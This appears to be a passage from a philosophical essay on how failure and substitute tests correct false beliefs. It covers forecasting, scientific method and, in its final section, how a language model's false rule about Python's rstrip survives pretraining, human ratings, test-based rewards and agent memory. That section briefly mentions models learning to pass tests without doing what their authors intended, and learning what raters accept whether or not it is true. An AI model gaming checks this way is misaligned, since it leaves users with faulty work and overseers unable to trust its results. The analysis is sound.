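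Many of those who keep the taboos would deny believing in them. One Texas fisherman told Mullen, about the taboo against turning a hatch cover upside down, "I don't believe it, but I still won't do it." He may have been cautious because leaving it the right way up is no trouble. But as long as he does so, he has no chance to find out that the taboo is false.

### Religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks that the word "belief" covers two attitudes. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that factual beliefs guide us in every setting, supply the background for whatever we imagine, and change when evidence contradicts them. A child who pretends that a wooden block is a telephone still knows that it is a block, and will not use it to call for help. Religious credences, according to Van Leeuwen, guide people mainly in religious settings, such as holy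 days and rites. They resist ordinary evidence, and people treat holding them as part of being a good member of the group.

Rita Astuti and Paul Harris (2008) told Vezo villagers in Madagascar about a man who had died and asked which capacities he still had. People who heard about his tomb and his family's duties to him were more likely to say that some of his mental capacities continued than people who heard about his body in a hospital. The villagers seem to have had two views of death, and the setting influenced which one they gave.

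If Van Leeuwen is right, Welby's paradox is much weaker. People could keep accurate factual beliefs for hunting and farming, as the Trobriand gardeners did, alongside credences that they did not rely on for that work.

Neil Levy replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that settings affect ordinary factual beliefs too. Much of what people accept from science, for instance, guides them only when something brings it to mind. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne argued in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016) that many religious people mean what they say more literally than Van Leeuwen thinks, and that their behaviour shows it.

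The clearest support for these critics comes from parents who rely on prayer when a child is dangerously ill. Seth Asser and Rita Swan (1998) collected 172 cases in the United States in which children died after their families withheld medical care for religious reasons. They judged that 140 of the children would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving with treatment. It is hard to argue that these parents did not really believe in healing by prayer, since they relied on it in the kind of crisis that Peirce used to distinguish full belief from opinion.

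Van Leeuwen can accept such cases, since he does not claim that everyone who recites a creed has the same attitude to it. That seems right, because two people can say the same sentence about prayer when only one of them will stay away from the hospital. But even a terrible failure may not correct that person's belief. A parent who believes that God heals those who pray, and also that God sometimes decides otherwise, can use the second belief to explain a child's death.

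### When being wrong is cheap

In politics, people can act on a false belief and hardly suffer for it, because one person's action makes so little difference. The economist Bryan Caplan developed this idea in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He assumed that people enjoy holding some beliefs more than others, whether or not they are true, and that they indulge this taste more when being wrong does them less harm. He called this *rational irrationality*.

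Suppose that a voter supports a tariff which would in fact leave her $10,000 worse off. If she made the decision alone, the mistake would cost her the full $10,000. In an election, her vote matters only if it decides the result. Her expected loss from voting the wrong way is

probability that her vote is decisive × loss from the policy

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) estimated that an average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, a voter who would lose $10,000 if her mistaken choice won has an expected loss from her own vote of about a sixtieth of a cent. She may still lose the $10,000 if enough other people vote as she does, but changing her vote would not prevent it, so she has almost no reason to reconsider her belief. By contrast, if she bought a car because she wrongly believed that its make was reliable,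 she would have to deal with the breakdowns herself.

Caplan's evidence came from a 1996 survey in which about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. The public was more pessimistic and more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and differences in income and ideology explained only part of the gap. This disagreement shows that the public was wrong only if the economists were right, which is more plausible on some questions than on others.

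Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman (2008) objected that many voters do not realise how little their vote matters, so they cannot be choosing to indulge themselves because of it. They may just not know much economics. I think this is a good objection to Caplan's psychology, but one vote still matters very little. Whatever made the voter favour the tariff, she will not learn from the result of her vote that she was mistaken.

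An experiment by John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2015) suggests that some political claims are insincere. The researchers asked American Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties tend to answer differently, such as whether unemployment had risen under a certain president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. Many people evidently had a more accurate answer available and had been giving the one that favoured their party. But part of the gap remained even with payment, and those who still gave the partisan answer were probably sincerely mistaken.

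### How well experts predict politics

People who study politics for a living know more than the average voter and make predictions all the time, but their predictions are often too vague to be proved wrong, and few people check them afterwards. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how accurate such experts were and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

From the mid-1980s until 2003 he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a governing party would gain seats, lose seats or keep about the same number. The experts gave a probability for each answer, making about 82,000 estimates in all.

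Tetlock looked at calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how well a person's probabilities match how often things happen. If someone is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely will occur. *Discrimination* is how well they give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that don't. Someone who says every day that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

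On average, the experts did little better than if they had given every possible answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain or nearly certain did not happen. The experts did better than undergraduates who had read short briefings, so knowledge helped somewhat, but specialists did hardly any better in their own field than experts from other fields.

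Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts who explain everything by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own speciality, where they knew enough to make a case for almost anything their big idea implied. They had generalised further than the foxes and seem to have been less willing to allow for exceptions.

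When their forecasts failed, many experts said that they had nearly been right, that the event was still coming, or that something unforeseeable had got in the way. People who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Such excuses are sometimes correct, but Tetlock objected that experts looked for them only when they failed, though luck might have been just as important when they succeeded.

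Weak feedback does not explain all of this. Politics may be too irregular for anyone to predict well several years ahead, as Kahneman and Klein thought. That would excuse poor discrimination but not poor calibration, because experts who cannot tell what will happen can still say so and give less extreme probabilities. The experts were too sure of themselves, and even in an unpredictable world they would have learned this if anyone had been checking their forecasts against the outcomes.

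### What keeping score changes

Later forecasting tournaments did score their predictions. An American intelligence agency funded the largest, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that entered with thousands of volunteers, who answered about 500 questions on world events. Most of the questions were resolved within a year, and they were exact enough to prevent arguments afterwards about who had been right.

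The organisers used the *Brier score*, a penalty that a weather forecaster had proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is

penalty = (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

The rule rewards people for giving the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks a ceasefire has a 70 per cent chance of holding, for example, is rewarded for saying 70 per cent.

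| Probability she announces | Penalty if it holds | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes a ceasefire has a 0.7 chance of holding does best to say 0.7 if her forecasts are scored for accuracy. On television, she might do better to say that it will certainly hold, since viewers like confidence and few of them will remember if she was wrong.

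Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in experiments within the tournament, less than an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 per cent. Working in teams also helped. Each year the organisers picked the most accurate 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams together. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 per cent of them kept that status the following year. If the first year's results had been luck, almost all of them would have lost it.

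These results show that people can forecast some political events well, and that scores can identify the people who do. They do not show how much scoring improves a given person, because the comparison groups received scores as well. The forecasts also covered shorter periods than many of those in Tetlock's earlier study, so the better results do not prove that the earlier experts lacked only feedback. Scoring clearly did stop forecasters from overlooking their failures. The volunteers had nothing practical at stake in most of the events, but a wrong forecast about a ceasefire, for example, still worsened their score.

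### Social rewards and penalties

People can suffer badly for holding the wrong beliefs of this kind, so it may seem wrong to say that nothing tests them. A politician who doubts the party's economic policy may lose their seat, and a family that skimps on a funeral may lose its neighbours' respect. People want to keep their friends and jobs, and what they say they believe can help or hinder them as surely as a wrong turning can make them miss a train.

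This is the strongest objection to treating such beliefs as free from practical tests, and the consequences it describes are real. But these penalties, like the danger that kept the Muscovite quiet about Stalin's purges, do not depend on whether the opinion is true. The politician would lose the seat for doubting a bad policy as readily as for doubting a good one, and the neighbours would respect a lavish funeral just as much if there were no ghosts. In both cases people can learn from failure which opinions others will accept, but not whether those opinions are true.

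Groups can even benefit from demanding beliefs and practices that have no other use. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) examined 83 religious and secular communes in nineteenth-century America. The religious communes that asked more of their members, such as giving up meat, tobacco or contact with outsiders, tended to last longer. The secular communes showed no such pattern. One explanation is that only committed people would put up with the demands, so those who stayed could trust one another. If so, the demands would have helped whether or not the doctrines behind them were true. The study was not an experiment, however, and communes that were already more united may have been able to demand more.

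Social rewards can favour true beliefs when the people who give them find out what happened and care about it. A pilot who keeps running ships aground will lose customers, and a tournament forecaster who is often wrong will fall in the rankings. Most groups have less reason to care whether their members are right about the distant past or the afterlife. They may care a great deal about who is loyal, and a claim that anyone can check does little to show loyalty, because outsiders will accept it too.

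## Tests that take the place of practical failure

For the tournament forecasters, a score took the place of practical failure. More generally, a *substitute test* is an experiment, prediction, proof or other procedure that can expose a false claim even when no one's practical aims depend on it.

### Weighing the air

In the 1640s, people who studied nature disagreed about what holds up a column of mercury in a glass tube. If someone fills a long tube with mercury and stands it upside down in a bowl of mercury, the column sinks to a height of about 76 centimetres, leaving an empty space at the top. Some thought the weight of the air pressing on the bowl held the column up. Others thought nature abhors a vacuum and allows only a small one. Both explanations fitted this result, and nobody's livelihood depended on which was right.

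The French mathematician Blaise Pascal found a way to test whether the mercury in a tube was held up by the weight of the air or by nature's abhorrence of a vacuum. There is less air above the top of a mountain than above its foot, so if the air's weight supports the mercury, the column should be shorter at the top. There was little reason to think that nature would abhor a vacuum less on a mountain. Pascal proposed the test in a letter to his brother-in-law, Florin Périer, in November 1647, and Périer carried it out on the Puy de Dôme the following September. The column was about 8 centimetres shorter at the summit. A monk watched a second tube at the bottom all day and saw no change, so the weather had not caused the difference.

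A refuted prediction is different from a practical failure, though a follower of Bain might equate them because Périer's climb was itself an action. Périer climbed to find out whether the column would shorten, and he would have found out either way, so the experiment would not have failed even if the result had disappointed him.

Pascal also committed himself beforehand to what would count against him, which matters because people are good at finding excuses afterwards, as Tetlock's experts did. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that an American government institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Researchers began around 2000 to declare that outcome in a public register before starting a trial, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a benefit.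 Other changes may explain part of the drop, but researchers who can choose their measure of success after seeing the results will seldom have to report a failure.

### Peirce's four methods

In *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce asked why people who inquire only to reach a firm opinion should not simply choose one and refuse to listen to anything against it. He called this the method of *tenacity*. For example, a friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed Peirce's mind about free trade. Someone who insists that fire does not burn will soon regret it, but many opinions carry no such risk. If death is the end of us, a person who firmly expects to go to heaven enjoys the belief and is never disappointed. Peirce thought that tenacity breaks down because meeting people who think differently unsettles a person's opinions.

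A state or a church can try to prevent this by teaching everyone the same doctrine and punishing dissent, which Peirce called the method of *authority*. He thought it worked far better than tenacity, and that there was perhaps no better method for most people. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed other things.

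Under the *a priori* method, people discuss things freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler preferred to fit the spheres around and inside the regular solids. Peirce compared this method to the development of taste, which follows fashion, and thought this was why metaphysicians had never reached lasting agreement.

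All these methods make opinion depend on something about people, whether their stubbornness, their rulers or their taste. Peirce argued that only the method of *science* lets opinion depend on an "external permanency", something that our thinking cannot affect and that affects, or could affect, everyone. Anyone could have carried a tube up the Puy de Dôme, and the mercury would have dropped whatever they believed. He added that science is the only method people can follow wrongly by its own standards. Under the method of authority, the only test of how a state chooses to suppress heresy is what the state thinks, whereas an investigator can discover through further investigation that a rule of investigation was bad.

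The method assumes that there are real things independent of our opinions, and Peirce admitted that it cannot prove this. He replied partly that science has been wonderfully successful at settling opinion, which is a weak reply, since by his own account some creeds have lasted for ages. He argued better in closing that people want their opinions to agree with the facts, and that there is no reason why the other three methods should produce that result. But this abandons his starting point that a firm opinion is all anyone wants.

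Scientists also depend heavily on authority. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, in a paper published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), estimated that 99 per cent of a scientist's beliefs rest solely on what others have observed. Peirce could answer that somebody could repeat the observations. But that possibility protects scientists only if somebody does repeat them, or if people who might cheat fear that somebody will.

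### Having nothing at stake

Peirce later argued that scientists can give up their conclusions easily because they risk nothing on them. If he was right, people can change a generalisation more easily in pure science than in practical life, and still being able to change it is one of the five conditions for correction. A hiker who has staked her life on a green patch marking water has a strong reason to keep hoping that it does.

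Christopher Hookway discusses this view in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*. He imagines a microbiologist who puts her life savings into a business based on her own discoveries, which gives her a reason not to test them too hard. But Hookway thinks Peirce's anxiety was excessive. If the business depends on a false theory, it will fail whatever she thinks, and the colleagues who test her work have not invested in the business.

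Most scientists have their reputations at stake even when they have no money in their theories. Campbell describes Arthur Darbishire, a student of one of the main opponents of Mendel's theory of inheritance, who published results against the theory in the early twentieth century. William Bateson, who defended the theory, questioned him closely about his data by letter, and another biologist criticised his analysis in print. Darbishire then publicly admitted his errors and described his earlier articles as attempts to refute Mendel at all costs. He changed his mind partly because of his own data, but only after people with the opposite bias had made him re-examine it.

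### Mach and Popper on success and survival

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach held that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources, and that we can tell them apart only by success. In *Knowledge and Error* (1905), he gives the example of a frog whose habit of snapping at flying insects also makes it snap at a moving scrap of cloth with a hook inside. Mach also retells a Chinese story about a man who had lost his axe and suspected his neighbour's son. To him, the boy walked, looked and talked exactly like a thief. Then the man found the axe where he had been digging, and the next day the boy no longer seemed like a thief.

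Lenin quoted Mach's remark about success and complained that Mach still kept practice out of the theory of knowledge, although everyone relies on practice to distinguish illusion from reality. But Mach could count more than practical results as success. According to Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, he regarded science as a continuing process in which people adapt their thoughts to facts and to their other thoughts. On this view, a correct prediction is a success even if it is no use to anyone. Mach's remark needs a qualification, familiar from success semantics, because two errors can cancel out and lead to success.

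The frog may die when its habit is tested. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that an animal may die because of a false expectation, whereas a person can put the expectation into words, try to refute it and live to propose another. Bain and Langer both thought that language lets people hold opinions apart from any action. It also lets other people test those opinions. The reader at home will never look for water in the desert valley, but a geologist who hears the reader's claim can go and drill there.

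Theories persist until people give them up, so Popper insisted that people say in advance what result would make them do so. *Popper and Darwinism* notes that Popper was nearly seventy when he borrowed Campbell's term "evolutionary epistemology" as a name for his view.

### Campbell's substitute selectors

Campbell thought all real gains in knowledge come from trying things without knowing which will work, and keeping those that do. Natural selection does this through the deaths of animals. Senses, thought and experiments do it faster and more safely, and Campbell called them *vicarious selectors*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Vicarious Selectors* explains that such a selector rejects in advance what something else would have rejected later.

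Suppose people want to know whether the ice on a pond will hold them. If they can only find out by walking on it, those who are wrong may drown. A blind person can tap the ice ahead with a cane, so that the cane goes through weak ice instead of the person. A sighted person may rule out a dark patch from the bank. An engineer can freeze slabs of different thickness in a tank, load them until they crack, and find that the load they bear grows roughly with the square of their thickness. Ice 10 centimetres thick should then bear about four times as much as ice 5 centimetres thick, even on a pond where nobody has walked.

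Errors become less harmful at each stage, but a substitute test is useful only to the extent that it predicts the result of what it replaces. Looking at the ice helps because dark patches are often ones that a stick would go through, and tapping helps because ice that breaks under a stick will also break under a person. These predictions can fail when conditions differ. Ice with frozen snow in it is weaker than clear ice of the same thickness, so people who follow a rule based on clear slabs could walk onto ice that will not hold them.

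Wayne Christensen and Clifford Hooker object in *The Organization of Knowledge* that Campbell never explains what makes one thing a substitute for another. They look for the explanation in how the substitute regulates a creature's behaviour and internal state. The link is fairly clear on the pond, because the stick and the foot meet the same ice. It is much less clear for research on the inside of a star. No one will ever die of a mistake about the inside of a star, so the research cannot be a way of anticipating such a death.

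Campbell's account of justification works better for the star. He held that we have reason to trust a scientific belief to the extent that facts about the world have plausibly helped to select it over its rivals. Competition between beliefs is not enough, since he noticed that variation, selection and reproduction described his relatives' small Appalachian churches just as well as they described science. Languages also vary and spread, but nothing about Portugal makes Portuguese the right language for it. Campbell thought Romanian would work as well there if it had a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork.

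Even in science, he added, how well a belief fits the world is only one of several things that determine whether it is kept. To survive, a scientific community also has to attract recruits, find them jobs and keep them loyal. These needs can conflict with finding the truth, for example when senior scientists use their power to protect their theories from younger rivals. Experiments and prediction competitions matter because they make the choice of beliefs depend more on how well they fit the world.

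### Duhem's problem

In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction cannot refute a single hypothesis. Physicists need many assumptions to derive a prediction, including assumptions about their instruments. If T is the theory they want to test and A stands for all the other assumptions, the argument runs:

If T and A are both true, the prediction is true.
The prediction is false.
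Therefore T and A are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic does not determine whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions used with it. Campbell called some appeals to this point "cop-outs", but in one case, keeping the theory led to the discovery of Neptune. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large body near Uranus. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place.

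Le Verrier later found a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly, and it was shifting faster than the pull of the known planets would cause. The modern figure for the excess is 43 seconds of arc per century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. In 1859 Le Verrier suggested that unknown matter near the sun was responsible, and astronomers searched without success for a planet they called Vulcan. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, but this change did not fit the moon's motion. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 seconds without an extra planet.

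It was reasonable to blame an unknown body both times. Suppose astronomers are 95 per cent sure of Newton's law and 60 per cent sure that no unknown body is disturbing a planet, and that the two questions are independent. The probability that they are right about both is 0.57, but the discrepancy shows that they are wrong about at least one. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.43, including 0.38 for the case where the law is right and there is an unknown body. If the discrepancy was equally likely in all the remaining cases, the law's new probability is 0.38/0.43, or 0.88. The last row of the table assumes a search that would find an existing body nine times out of ten.

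| What astronomers know | Newton's law is right | There is no unknown body |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discrepancy | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| After the discrepancy | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| After a search finds nothing | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Astronomers could not choose between the explanations from the discrepancies alone, but they could look for an unknown planet. If they found it, the probability of the law would return to 0.95. If scientists had to drop a theory at its first failed prediction, they would have abandoned Newton's law in 1846, just before it led them to Neptune. They can reasonably protect a theory by changing another assumption if they can test that change separately.

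Practical failure has the same problem, and a baker whose loaf does not rise may be less likely than a scientist to identify her mistake. If she needs bread by morning, she can buy fresh yeast, borrow another oven and use her neighbour's recipe all at once, and she will get her loaf without learning what went wrong. An experimenter who wants to know the cause will change one thing at a time, as Périer tried to do by leaving a second tube at the foot of the mountain.

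### From success to truth

When a theory passes many such tests, scientists usually conclude that it is at least roughly true. In *Real Realism* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher defended this conclusion by starting from everyday life. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. When people regularly find their way with a map, we can compare the map with the streets, and we usually find that it is accurate in the respects they relied on.
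2. Regular success of this kind is therefore evidence of accuracy.
3. Scientists have regular success of the same kind when they rely on theories about things nobody can see, such as atoms.
4. We have no reason to think that the link between success and accuracy stops where our eyesight does.

Kitcher modelled this on Galileo, who in 1609 showed Venetian officials ships through his telescope about two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. The officials could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to come into view. Nobody could check its view of Jupiter's moons this way, but Galileo's opponents had no good reason to say that a telescope accurate for ships was inaccurate for the sky.

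Critics can reply that the fourth step assumes too much. We know how often an inaccurate map still gets people home because we can check maps against the streets, but we cannot inspect atoms to find out how often a false theory about them would succeed. The stag's success in the forest was likewise poor evidence about the salt flat.

The philosopher Larry Laudan went further in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), listing theories that he considered successful in their day but that scientists now reject. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medieval medicine, phlogiston in chemistry and the ether in optics. He argued that if so many successful theories were false, success is a poor reason to think that present ones are true. This argument is often called the *pessimistic induction*.

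Some items on the list are weak. Doctors who tried to balance the humours had many satisfied patients, but most of those patients would have recovered anyway. The ether, which physicists have since abandoned, is much harder to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel took light to be waves in the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to fill all space. In 1818 Siméon Poisson, who disagreed with him, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

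One reply to Laudan is that a list of successful false theories proves little by itself, because it leaves out how many successful theories are true. Suppose that scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true and all of those succeed. If 10 per cent of the 900 false theories also succeed, Laudan could list 90 successful false theories, although more than half of the successful theories (100 out of 190) would be true. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the example does not show that most successful theories are true.

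Kitcher replied that we should credit success only to the parts of a theory that produced it. Poisson's derivation of the bright spot relied on the way waves reinforce and cancel one another, which physicists still accept, but not on any particular account of what the waves travelled through. But people may be able to separate these parts from the rest only in hindsight. In the 1870s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets. He would probably have counted this substance, the ether, among the parts that produced the theory's success.

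Kitcher's reply still seems right about what to conclude from past successes, though it helps little in predicting which parts of present theories will survive. The prediction of Newton's law for Mercury's orbit is off by 43 seconds of arc a century, but engineers still use the law to send probes to the planets. Its long success was good evidence that it would keep working for slow bodies in weak gravity.

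### Proof in mathematics

In mathematics, a claim can hold in every case anyone will ever meet and still be false. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya suggested that if you count from 1 to any larger whole number, the numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three, and 1 counts as even because it has no prime factors. The claim first fails at 906,150,257, so someone could check it every day for a lifetime without finding an exception.

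Mathematicians exposed Pólya's mistake by calculation, without any practical failure. They establish general claims by proof, in which each step has to follow from earlier ones. People can make mistakes in proofs too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the gap in it. But a reader can find such a gap by checking the argument, without a failed attempt to colour a map. Computers can now check every step, even in proofs that AI systems have found.

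### A difference of degree

A generalisation can be theoretical and still have a check. How well people can correct it depends on how many of the five conditions hold when they act on it or test it. People act on the belief that ghosts feed on offerings, for example, but cannot see it fail. Newton's law as applied to Mercury was about as theoretical as a claim can be, since an error of 43 seconds of arc affected no one's plans. Astronomers tested it anyway, noticed the failure, ruled out other explanations and changed their theory, though this took more than fifty years.

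A claim can also become easier to correct when it gains a practical use. General relativity had almost none in 1915, but engineers now have to allow for it in the clocks of navigation satellites, and if it were badly wrong, drivers would be shown the wrong location. Practical failure often happens without anyone arranging it, but somebody has to think of a substitute test, pay for it and accept the result. Many opinions are never tested this way because nobody has bothered. Others can't be tested this way until their holders make them more definite. For instance, people who say that everything happens for a reason seldom say what they would expect to see if that were false.

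## Whether failure can check the generalisations of an artificial system

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. Its estimates depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The model learns from some texts and tasks and then responds to new ones, so it generalises, whether or not we credit it with beliefs. Some of its generalisations will be false. Failure can correct them better at some stages of training or use than at others, because the five conditions for correction do not hold equally throughout.

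### A false rule about file names

Suppose a model has picked up a false rule about the programming language Python. Python has a command, `rstrip`, that removes characters from the end of a piece of text. If given ".txt", it treats this as a set of characters and removes full stops, t's and x's until it reaches a different character. Many programmers have assumed that it removes only the ending ".txt" from a file name.

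| File name | Result under the false rule | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | notes | notes |
| invoice.txt | invoice | invoice |
| report.txt | report | repor |
| tax.txt | tax | ta |

The false rule gives the right result for most names and damages the rest without an error message. So many programmers made this mistake that Python's developers added a separate command, `removesuffix`, in 2020. Current models may well avoid the mistake, but the example is simple enough to follow through each stage.

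### Predicting text

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain how this works. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that more probable in the same context. The usual penalty is

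penalty = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that at a certain point 70 per cent of the programs in the training text use `rstrip`, and the rest use a correct command. A model that gives `rstrip` a probability of 0.7 there has an average penalty of 0.61. It would do worse with 0.5 (0.69) or 0.95 (0.93). Nobody runs the programs, so these penalties would be the same if `rstrip` were the right command.

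If we count predicting as the action, most of the five conditions hold very well. The model relies on the rule to predict, the training procedure registers every error, and the weights can change. The procedure also calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty. This attributes the error more exactly than the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, though to weights rather than to generalisations. But a false rule often doesn't make the prediction fail. When a programmer has made the same mistake, the false rule helps the model predict the program correctly.

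Some texts do expose the error. A programmer may ask in an online forum why a file is now called "repor", and someone may explain. To predict the explanation, the model needs the right rule. It may then answer a direct question correctly but still misuse `rstrip` when it writes a program, because training has rewarded it for predicting both correct explanations and faulty code. This is a little like the person who says that most dogs are harmless but freezes when one appears.

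Prediction is a much better check when the text follows the facts exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A false rule about which moves are legal would have led to wrong predictions, and the model developed internal states that track the position on the board.

### Ratings by people

Companies next train the model on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same request and rank them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Another program learns to predict their rankings, and the company adjusts the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it according to the rewards they receive.

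A rater who reads a program containing `rstrip` may see nothing wrong with it. Training then rewards the program and strengthens the false rule behind it. A rater who knows what `rstrip` does, or who tries the program on report.txt, will rank it lower. At this stage a false generalisation leads to failure only if a person detects that it is false, so where raters share a mistake, the model learns what they will accept, whether or not it is true.

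In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call such ratings "prejudgement" because the rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Both opinions are human, but only the eater's depends on how the cake turned out.

### Results that a computer can check

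For some tasks, a computer can check the outcome. The model writes a program, the computer runs it on a set of tests, and the model gets a reward if the program passes. Mathematical proofs allow an even stricter check, because a computer can check each step and reject an invalid one, however convincing it would look to a human rater. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written in a formal language and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

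Tests expose the false rule about file names only if they include a name ending in t or x. Suppose one name in ten ends this way. If the tests use five names chosen at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them exposes the error (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With fifty names, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. When the tests miss the error, the program passes and training strengthens the false rule. A model may also learn to pass tests without doing what their authors wanted.

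When one result covers a whole attempt, it is harder than in pretraining to tell which generalisation caused a failure. The simplest methods make every step of a failed attempt less likely, including the correct ones. Over many attempts, the correct steps also appear in successes, so training can gradually separate them from the mistake, as a dog can learn to respond differently to a tone and a light if they sometimes occur separately.

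Many methods also compare several attempts at the same task. If every attempt uses `rstrip` and fails, the comparison gives no reason to favour any of them. At least one attempt has to use a different command, just as players of the bee game had to harvest from a bee they had been avoiding.

### Work with tools

An *agent* is a system in which a model can take actions, such as running programs and opening files, and use the results to choose its next action. If an agent renames some files and then lists the folder, "repor" will appear in the list. The agent may overlook it, or correct that one name as an oddity and keep the false rule. But it can try the command on a dozen other names in a few seconds, which gives it much more opportunity to find out what went wrong than a baker has with one oven and a loaf to deliver.

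If the agent does work out how `rstrip` behaves, the discovery becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step, but the model's weights stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that learning from text in this way can work much like adjusting the weights, but they point out that the learning does not last. The next session starts from the same weights, and the agent may repeat the mistake.

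### Learning after release

Suppose nobody notices "repor" until a user looks for the report a week later. The failure affects the user, and the model has no record of it. The user can point out the mistake, but the correction stays in that conversation unless the system saves it or the company uses the conversation to train a later model.

By 2026 several companies offered ways to carry information between sessions. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) reviews some of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can save notes in files and consult them later. OpenAI's ChatGPT stores memories that users can inspect, edit and delete, and can also refer to past conversations. Some users report that Claude Code tidies its notes between sessions and resolves contradictions in them, although Miteski treats this as unconfirmed. These features change what the model reads but not its weights.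 Miteski thinks personal notes should stay outside the weights, so that the user still benefits when the company updates the model.

A note that `rstrip` can remove too many letters could correct the agent's later work for that user, though not for anyone else. Notes can also preserve mistakes through the hot stove effect. Python versions from before October 2020 lack `removesuffix`, so an agent on an old computer might find that the command fails and make a note to avoid it. After the user updates Python, the agent could go on avoiding a command that now works, and its other methods would give it no reason to reconsider.

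Miteski calls this kind of problem entrenchment. One proposed remedy is for the system to occasionally set aside its most influential notes, repeat old tasks without them, and see whether the results get worse. That could lead the agent to drop its note about `removesuffix`, but Miteski reports no test of the remedy.

### Dreyfus on needs and bodies

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that learning from examples would not make a machine generalise as people do. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) tells a story about a neural network, a program with adjustable connections, that the American army trained to find tanks in photographs of a forest. It did well on unseen photographs from the same sets but failed on newly taken ones. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day. The network had learned to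 detect shadows. In the article *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), he and his brother Stuart call the story a legend, so it is poor evidence about any real network.

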